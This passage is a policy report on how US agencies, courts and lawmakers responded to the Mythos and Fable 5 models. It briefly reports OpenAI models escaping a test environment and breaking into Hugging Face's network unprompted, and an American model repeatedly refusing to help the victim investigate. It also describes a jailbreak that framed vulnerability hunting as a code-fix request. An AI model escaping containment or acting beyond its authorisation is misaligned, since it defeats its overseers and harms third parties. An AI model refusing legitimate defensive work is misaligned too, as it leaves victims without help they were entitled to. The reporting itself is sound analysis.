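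Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Warner's claim about speed is more plausible now that an AI model can break into a fairly secure network in hours without human help.

The conditions still favored the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that limit cyberattacks in the public versions, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A company with good monitoring might notice an intruder in well under five hours. Even so, AISI admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

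AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for any Mythos model, though it expects to test other companies' models. CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, allows a rough comparison. Models must complete simulated attacks from beginning to end. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29% and Mythos 5 at 37%, while Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

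Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore perform almost equally well on this measure, and GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy. This suggests that the Mythos of spring 2026 would also have struggled against a network this secure, though one benchmark is weak evidence. If Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems in hours, either they were probably easier targets than Zero Energy or the NSA's own experts helped. Emil Michael described the Pentagon's software as antiquated and sloppy, so some of these systems may well have been easier.

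## The restrictions on Mythos and whether the test caused them

On June 12, 2026, the day after Warner's remark, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic and several news organizations traced the order to a warning from Amazon about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of the model. When Warner's remark spread later that month, many people assumed instead that the test on classified systems had prompted the order.

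The order is also easy to confuse with the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation, which came three months earlier, resulted from a contract dispute and has gone through the courts separately.

### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. An official later told Axios that the administration had tried to get the company to delay the release and that Anthropic had declined (Uren, 2026, *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*).

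On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked to US officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Uren, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that Jassy said users might be able to jailbreak the models, getting around their safeguards by prompting them in unusual ways. Officials had some reason to take the warning seriously, because Amazon is a Glasswing partner and a major investor in Anthropic and could have lost money from a false alarm.

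According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government issued the order after learning of their report.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

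The department used export controls, restrictions on supplying sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. These can apply inside the country, because a foreign engineer who learns a technology in California can take the knowledge home. The order therefore covered foreign nationals in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow reported that this was the first time the government had applied export controls directly to an AI model rather than to hardware.

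Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic objected the same evening, saying the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a request for repairs can produce a list of weaknesses that the safeguards might have blocked if the user had asked for it directly. The company said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

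Anthropic's fuller account on June 30 was slightly less favorable to Fable because it disclosed the exploit code, which the first statement had not mentioned. But Anthropic had also tested how unusual the code was, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model.

Anthropic explained the failure by saying that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure lets through something harmless rather than something dangerous. By this account, Amazon had gotten into that safety margin but had not reached the abilities it protects.

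Officials could still reasonably worry that one gap meant there were others. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, would give anyone with a Fable account most of what Mythos can do. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one without success, but the company conceded that someone would probably find one eventually.

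Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. The criteria are how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score very low on added ability. It might score higher on ease of use and ease of discovery, since asking a model to fix some code takes little skill or imagination.

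On the published evidence, then, the bypass was minor. Nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, though, which wanted the order lifted.

The company also objected to the process. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a law with transparent and fair procedures. It warned that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because none can make its safeguards perfect.

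### How access returned

Three Anthropic researchers, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, were due to meet Commerce Department officials on June 15, according to Willison's (2026) summary of an Axios article about personality clashes behind the order. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

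On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after almost three weeks offline.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. (CyberScoop printed 99.9%, a stronger claim than Anthropic made.) If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did.

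The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

The company also listed commitments to the government. It would:

- give designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
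- assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators;
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide computing power for government testing and research.

It is hard to tell how much of this was a condition for ending the controls. Anthropic described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests that officials saw themselves as licensing the model, although the executive order President Trump signed on June 2 made pre-release testing voluntary.

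The June controls have not applied since, and as of December 2026 the limits on who can use Mythos are Anthropic's own.

### Whether the classified test was the real reason

Chomsky, for example, claims in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* that the test led to the order. The headline continues "after Mythos 5 penetrates NSA systems", but neither Warner nor the two anonymous officials had specified Mythos 5 in their published remarks.

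Other evidence besides the dates supports the theory that the test caused the restrictions. General Rudd, the head of the NSA, knew the results before the order, since Warner was quoting him by June 11. He would normally have reported something so serious to the Pentagon or the White House. The Commerce Department's letter gave no detailed reason, so officials could have had one they did not want to state. If CAISI thought even the original safeguards were very strong, a minor gap in them seems a poor reason for such a drastic order.

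The order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations could use and which doesn't have the safeguards that Amazon's finding concerned. An order addressing only Fable's safeguards could have left Mythos 5 out. But Fable and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so an order written to control the technology would naturally name both.

The timing is weak evidence that the test caused the restrictions. Jassy warned officials on June 11, the same day as Warner's remark, so his warning explains the date of the order just as well. The public could first have heard of the results from Warner, but the agencies had them earlier. The government still let Anthropic release both models on June 9, although officials had reportedly asked for a delay.

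The order also exempted Mythos Preview, which is probably the version the agencies tested. If the results had alarmed officials enough to restrict Anthropic's models, it would have been odd to leave that one available.

The way the dispute ended also suggests that the test was not the main reason for the controls. The government lifted them after Anthropic added a classifier to Fable, which does not change what Mythos can do on a classified network. It also allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the controls on Fable. Officials who mainly feared the stronger version would probably not have let it return first, though they may have trusted a few American organizations with a model they did not want foreigners to use.

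The test could have led to the restrictions even though the agencies had authorized it, as people who reject the theory often point out. An authorized test can still reveal a frightening ability, and officials who had seen Mythos find flaws in their own networks might well have wanted to keep it from foreign governments.

No official has publicly connected the test with the order, and neither of the anonymous officials who described the test did so in the published reports. Their silence is weak evidence against a link, because the government does not usually explain such decisions. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

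Amazon's warning explains both the timing of the order and the repair that ended it, and nothing published shows that the test caused the order. The test results may have made some officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances about Fable, which would make the test a contributing cause. But this is a guess unless someone shows that the people who drafted the order knew the results and relied on them.

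### Objections from security experts, lawmakers and allies

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to ask the administration to lift the order. They said the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press report in SecurityWeek. Many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits and training. They also said it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly.

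The two parts of this argument are in tension. If other models are about as good, defenders lose little without Mythos, but if it is one of the best tools available, there is more reason to keep it from hostile governments. The signers can reply that attackers with good alternatives lose almost nothing under a ban, while defenders have to interrupt work they have already built around the model.

That reply is more convincing for finding flaws than for exploiting them, because Epoch AI had found that Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in exploitation. Anthropic itself wrote on June 30 that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, which is hard to reconcile with the letter supporting restored access to it.

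Uren reported that lawmakers were uneasy about how the White House had reached its decision, and that Anthropic's competitors feared they could be next. Warner later joined in the criticism, but he did not oppose all government intervention, since he wanted mandatory testing.

Uren criticized both sides. He wrote that phone calls from Amazon's chief executive are a poor way to manage national security risks, and that a formal assessment of new models would be better. He also thought Anthropic had needlessly antagonized an administration that already disliked it, and should have agreed when officials asked it to reassess its safeguards.

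The order also shut out friendly governments. Straight Arrow reported that AISI lost access to Mythos, although it had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. AISI was testing Mythos 5 again in July. On June 22, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier models could sharply change cyber threats within months. At the time, the order still barred every member except the United States from using one of the models most relevant to that warning.

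### The supply-chain-risk designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

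On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion. Both actions were unrelated to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April.

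Hegseth had used two different laws, one of which requires companies to bring challenges in a particular appeals court. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice, as *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) explains, and the two courts have reached opposite results.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
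| Early ruling | March 26: judge blocks it temporarily | April 8: judges decline to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August 27: judge blocks it permanently | September 25: judges uphold it, 2–1 |
| Next step | None reported | October 13: Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

In California, the government argued that the Pentagon has to trust the developer of a frontier model because it cannot inspect the model as it would a rifle. The government's lawyer said Anthropic could add a hidden restriction in any update, and the model might then refuse an order in the middle of an operation. He also said an Anthropic executive had once questioned the use of the company's technology in an active operation.

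Anthropic's lawyer replied that every frontier model is equally opaque, so opacity could not explain why the Pentagon had singled out one company. He added that a saboteur would have accepted any contract terms rather than argue in public about autonomous weapons.

At the July 30 hearing, Judge Rita Lin also asked about the government's behavior after March. She said that if the Pentagon really believed Anthropic might poison its models, it seemed inconsistent for the Pentagon to use them more, as the press had reported. The government's lawyer objected that the question called for confidential information, and said that later events involving Mythos were not part of the official record of the decision. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had been using Mythos for months by the time of the hearing.

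On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it due process and broken the law on how agencies make decisions. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check" for retaliation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

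The D.C. Circuit sided with the government four weeks later. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk under the second law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

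Anthropic has asked the judges who decided the case, or the full court, to hear it again. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

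The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the September decision stands, and the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the second law even though Lin has blocked the designation under the first.

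### Why parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

On June 19, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, told some of its analysts that they would lose access to Mythos. Defense One, citing two people familiar with the matter, attributed the loss to the June 12 export controls rather than the supply-chain-risk designation.

The order barred foreigners and the NSA's analysts are American, so the agency probably lost access because Anthropic switched Mythos 5 off for all its customers. This explanation also fits what Joshi's official said about the red teams, whose authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing, a program that the controls disrupted.

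It does not explain the week between the shutdown and the notice to the analysts. The NSA may have been running its own copy of the model, which Anthropic could not simply switch off, or the agency may have needed time to work out which uses the order affected.

The loss was also only partial. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so the agency may have kept earlier versions of the model, as one of Defense One's sources suggested.

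The episode is further evidence that the classified test did not cause the order. Officials reacting to flaws in their own classified networks would have wanted the NSA's red teams to keep looking for more, and would probably have made sure the order did not stop them. More likely, the people who wrote the order were thinking about Fable's public users and did not foresee its effect on the NSA.

The June 26 approval may have restored the agency's access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not name the organizations it covered.

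### The December request on cryptography

By the end of the year, the NSA had a different worry about Anthropic's models. *The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption, and to limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

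A weakness in cryptography is usually harder to fix than the software flaws that Mythos looks for. A programmer can usually fix a faulty login page by changing a few lines of code. If the mathematics behind a type of encryption is weak, every product that uses it is exposed, even if it uses it correctly, and the owners have to switch to another type of encryption.

VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption in question but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause, but it was unclear whether all of them had.

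In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which NIST adopted to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

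The companies did not mention being asked to pause or agreeing to do so. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They would have had little reason to include that argument if they had fully accepted a pause, but it does not show that they refused one.

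According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports on December 8 and said it was not slowing AI. The agency could believe that and still have asked for a pause in one narrow field, so its response does not settle whether it made the request.

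## Testing rules and access for defenders

In response to Mythos, Warner wanted a law requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before release, while Garbarino wanted the people who defend government networks to have such models soon. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, offered a voluntary version of both. He signed it before either man made his best-known remark about Mythos. As of early December, Congress is not known to have passed a law on either.

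### Warner's argument for mandatory testing

Warner's remark about classified systems was an example in a longer argument, which runs roughly like this:

- A model like Mythos could do serious damage in the wrong hands.
- The government learned this because Anthropic chose to restrict the model and share it.
- Another developer might release an equally capable model without telling anyone.
- Voluntary testing would miss that model, so testing should be mandatory.

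The correction of "broke into" barely weakens the claim that such models are dangerous. Apart from the NSA's test, Mythos Preview wrote a FreeBSD exploit without help and took over a simulated company network. The correction does make the matter less urgent, because nobody has shown that the model broke into nearly all of the country's best-protected networks. But Warner needed only the weaker claim that a model can find and exploit flaws in important software, and the published tests support it.

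The correction helps him in one way, because a test in which agencies learned about flaws in their own systems with the developer's cooperation is better evidence for the value of testing than a break-in would have been. But the test was voluntary, so it can't show that mandatory testing is necessary.

Anthropic chose to share Mythos, and the NSA was using it within two weeks of the announcement. The government would probably have learned of the ability soon anyway, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first result on the simulated network by May. But even a few weeks' warning is useful when serious flaws take weeks to repair.

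Most of the disagreement is about whether another company would behave differently. The line about "a less ethical CEO" comes from an unsourced transcript on a blog, but Warner made the same point on the record in July, when he told Virginia reporters, "We cannot just leave this to the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers*).

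The record since June supports both sides. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on June 26 after talks with the administration, according to an August letter from Warner and four other Democratic senators to administration officials. That suggests the main American developers will cooperate without a law. But Anthropic, Warner's example of a responsible company, had reportedly declined officials' request to delay Fable 5. If the most cautious developer sometimes refuses such requests, it is reasonable to plan for less cautious developers refusing them too.

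The developers least likely to volunteer for testing may also be the hardest to regulate under American law. In June, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cited the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, lag the best closed ones by six to nine months. By that estimate, counting from April, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. If a Chinese company published it, the US government would have trouble collecting a fine and could not recall the copies. Mandatory testing would therefore cover American companies well but give much less protection against models developed elsewhere.

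### What the June 2 order offers

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers models based on their cybersecurity abilities and sets no threshold for size or cost. It tells agencies to develop classified benchmarks of those abilities. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the head of CISA and others. The director is General Rudd, whose account of Mythos Warner had repeated. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

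Under the order, developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The access period has no minimum and comes before the release to those partners. Several summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, say it comes before public release, which could be months later. For Mythos Preview, a full 30 days would have started in early March, before Project Glasswing's partners received the model on April 7.

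The order doesn't say whose staff will test a particular model. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the testing arrangements, and they must consult the Commerce Department, which runs the testing center CAISI. In May, CyberScoop had cited a *Washington Post* report of a dispute inside the administration over who would do the testing.

Taking part is voluntary. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance", meaning government permission before release. The White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

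The signed order was a compromise. Trump canceled a signing event planned for May 21 because he disliked an earlier draft. He told reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. That draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days of access, which the signed order cut to 30, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

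*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, argues that the order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutions, including the classified benchmarks and a review period run by the government. That seems right, because once the NSA has a threshold and a routine for examining models, Congress or a later president could make the examination compulsory without creating much that is new. The June 12 directive, issued ten days after the order, showed that the administration was willing to restrict a model by other means.

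The arrangements were due by August 1. Three days later, Sen. Mark Warner and his colleagues were still asking which officials made the decisions, whether outside experts could help with the benchmarks, and how a company could appeal. In a letter published by his office, they said that a rigorous and predictable process would need a statute. They asked for a reply within 30 days, and the administration is not known to have published one.

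### What Warner's bill would require

Warner introduced his own bill on July 21. The U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a company to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone needs them to run a copy of it. A company that failed to provide access would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

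The minimum fine comes to $36.5 million for a full year. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could afford that, so a court or the Justice Department would have to go well above the minimum to deter one determined to ignore the rule.

The bill covers more kinds of danger than the executive order does. It applies to models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, based at NIST, would work out how to measure this. Its members would come from government, AI companies and independent research.

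But the bill only requires developers to give the NSA access to a model. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that they would not need permission to release it or have to fix anything the NSA found. The agency would just "share relevant guidance". An unscrupulous developer could therefore release a dangerous model unchanged after showing it to the NSA, though the government would gain three weeks to warn people and start repairs.

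Warner has compared mandatory testing to safety rules for drugs and cars, but his bill is weaker than either because it sets no standard that a model has to pass. The Food and Drug Administration can refuse to let a company sell a drug. American carmakers certify their own cars, but they must meet binding standards and the government can order recalls.

By July, Warner was citing a different case, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being told to. This is more alarming than the Mythos test because nobody had authorized the intrusion. Warner told reporters that anyone who was not scared by it "ought to be".

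The escape is a weaker argument for this particular bill, though, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing the models, and the bill requires access only 21 days before release. A company could comply fully and still have the same accident a month before release. The bill is better suited to a case like Mythos, where the main worry was who might get the model once it was available.

### Delay, capacity and concentrated power

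Trump's worry about losing ground to China applies more strongly to a mandatory wait than to a voluntary one. A competitor may release a better model during the three weeks, and defenders would have to wait for a model that could help them. The bill does not say whether changing the model during the 21 days would restart the wait, which matters because developers often adjust their models until shortly before launch.

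The bill's three-week delay may do less harm than it seems. A company can run its own final tests during that time, and the voluntary order already allows for a longer period. Shutting down a model after launch is also disruptive. Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks after the June 12 directive, about as long as the bill's waiting period, and customers had already started using it. A predictable wait before launch would have done less damage than that sudden shutdown. But a mandatory wait would apply to every frontier model, while only a few would ever be shut down.

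It is less clear that the government could finish the testing in 21 days. AISI spent more than 1,000 hours probing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Each tester would have 15 working days, or about 120 hours, so the same effort would need nine people working full-time. The NSA can probably find nine people for one model, but several companies might submit models in the same month. The bill's section on testing provides no new money, and King & Spalding note that it doesn't specify what happens if the agency runs out of time.

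A slow test would not delay the developer, since release does not depend on the NSA finishing, but it would be less useful. The bill as introduced leaves this problem to the agency. Congress could avoid it by paying for more testers or by concentrating on the models that score highest on the benchmarks.

The Stimson Center essay warns more broadly that the reaction to Mythos is concentrating power over AI in a few companies and government agencies. It argues that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies they dislike, and it mentions the administration's earlier fight with Anthropic over military use of Claude. It also says that the time and money spent keeping models away from attackers would do more good if spent repairing organizations' systems.

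Warner's bill gives some grounds for this concern. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and it would receive a working copy of every American frontier model three weeks before anyone else could buy it. The bill's access rule sets no limits on what the agency could do with the copy. The executive order at least calls for rules on use, confidentiality and protection against insiders. Holding so many valuable models in one place would also attract foreign spies.

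However, the bill would not let the NSA block a release, so it would give the agency less power over a company than the Commerce Department exercised in June without a new law. The five senators argued that a public framework would make such interventions more predictable. An amendment that let the NSA use the models only for testing could also remove much of the danger.

Testing and repair don't have to compete. The bill would create a secure test-bed where operators of power plants, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could see, before a new model is released, what it might do to their systems. If that worked, they would learn from the tests what to repair first. Other federal agencies could also use the test-bed but would have to cover the cost.

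### Which civilian agencies had Mythos

Garbarino watched Anthropic's demonstration in May and said in June, "We need access to these frontier models to be able to protect our systems." The military and intelligence side of the government already had access. By mid-May the Defense Department said it was using Mythos to find vulnerabilities, despite having blacklisted Anthropic. CISA reportedly still had no access at that point.

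This was an odd way to divide the work, because CISA helps protect the civilian agencies, which hold tax, health and benefit records, and advises the companies that run power and water systems. The committee aide who attended the demonstration specifically mentioned "our civilian cyber defenders" when arguing for access. At about the same time, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to get advanced models early, CyberScoop reported. No one argued as publicly for giving the models to the spy agencies but not to CISA.

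CISA reportedly had access by late June and was auditing government code with Mythos by July. CAISI, also a civilian body, had tested Fable 5's safeguards. Published accounts do not list all the civilian agencies with access, so it is hard to tell how far Garbarino got what he wanted.

The June 2 order also gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools. These tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate", but the order set no deadline for providing those models. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with help from the NSA and CISA, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order gives the clearinghouse no role in screening AI models, although the Stimson Center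 describes it as a body for doing so.

An incident in July is some of the best evidence for Garbarino's view. While investigating the intrusion by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese model because an American one kept refusing to help, according to the senators' letter. Safeguards that stop a model from helping attackers can also stop it from helping a victim investigate an intrusion. Giving vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos, would avoid this, though every additional user could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

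### CISA's missing staff

Access to a model is of limited use without people to act on what it finds. Anthropic's own program had produced thousands of suspected flaws faster than people could check them, and CISA, which had lost staff, would have the same problem.

CISA has lost nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025, mostly senior career officials, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The administration described the losses as returning CISA to its original mission. Warner suspected that the administration was punishing the agency for its work on election security in 2020. In June, five of the ten regional directors were acting directors. The administration had proposed cutting more than $700 million from the agency's 2027 budget.

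Later that month, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, pledged to rehire 600 people. In his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Secretary Mullin’s Pledge* (2026), Sen. Mark Warner called this "progress worth acknowledging" but said that more than 1,000 people had been pushed out. Hiring all 600 would replace fewer than 60% of them.

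Warner, who gave these figures, is a critic of the administration, but the pledge suggests that officials also thought the cuts had gone too far. Experience may be harder to restore than staff numbers, and CISA would need experienced people to check Mythos's findings. In a June 16 letter, Warner asked the agency how experienced its incoming hires were compared with the people who had left. It is unclear how many of the 600 have started work.

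### Guardrails and state law

Garbarino did not want to slow AI development. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, he told the Punchbowl audience that the government should "be involved in testing" and that guardrails had to be in place. He didn't say whether testing should be mandatory, so his position is compatible with both the executive order and Warner's bill. He was pleased that the order included CISA.

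He also said that federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, "should be part of it". Its supporters want developers to follow one set of rules rather than up to 50. The main risk is that Congress could replace stronger state protections with weaker ones, or with very little.

Garbarino praised a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 4 draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

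Obernolte introduced a bill, with Trahan as a cosponsor, on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely mainly on outside auditors rather than the NSA. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements depend on the developer's size:

- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
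- At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer would also face assessments by private organizations that the Commerce Department licenses.

According to the lawmakers' summary, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules.

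The bill focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An automated cyberattack could qualify. But a foreign government could use a model to copy secrets from a classified network without killing anyone or damaging property, so the kind of attack that made Mythos famous could fall outside the definition. The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include authorized tests like the NSA's.

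### What has become law

| Measure | Who would test or assess | Mandatory? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, with the NSA setting the threshold | No | In force since June 2 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061 | NSA | Access yes, approval no | Introduced July 21 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Independent auditors and licensed private organizations | Yes, for large developers | In committee since July 23 |

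At the end of August, PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* still listed Warner's bill only as introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the House bill pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Neither is known to have advanced since. In July, King & Spalding said Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ended.

The measures could also become law as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress passes nearly every year and often combines with the intelligence bill. The law on the NSA's AI Security Center, which Warner's bill would amend, passed this way in December 2024. Congress is not known to have added either Warner's testing rule or the FRONTIER Act to this year's defense or intelligence bills.

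Mythos comes up more in the speeches than in the legal texts. The Stimson Center credits Mythos with changing the administration's approach, but the executive order does not mention the model or the classified test. Officials may have had the test results when they wrote the order, which came nine days before Warner's remark.

The testing rules in Warner's bill do not mention Mythos either. Parts of them seem to be older than the model, because they direct the NSA to use resources provided under a 2023 order on AI that Trump revoked in January 2025. Neither the FRONTIER Act's definitions nor its rules for safety frameworks mention Mythos. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's 2025 law on advanced AI.

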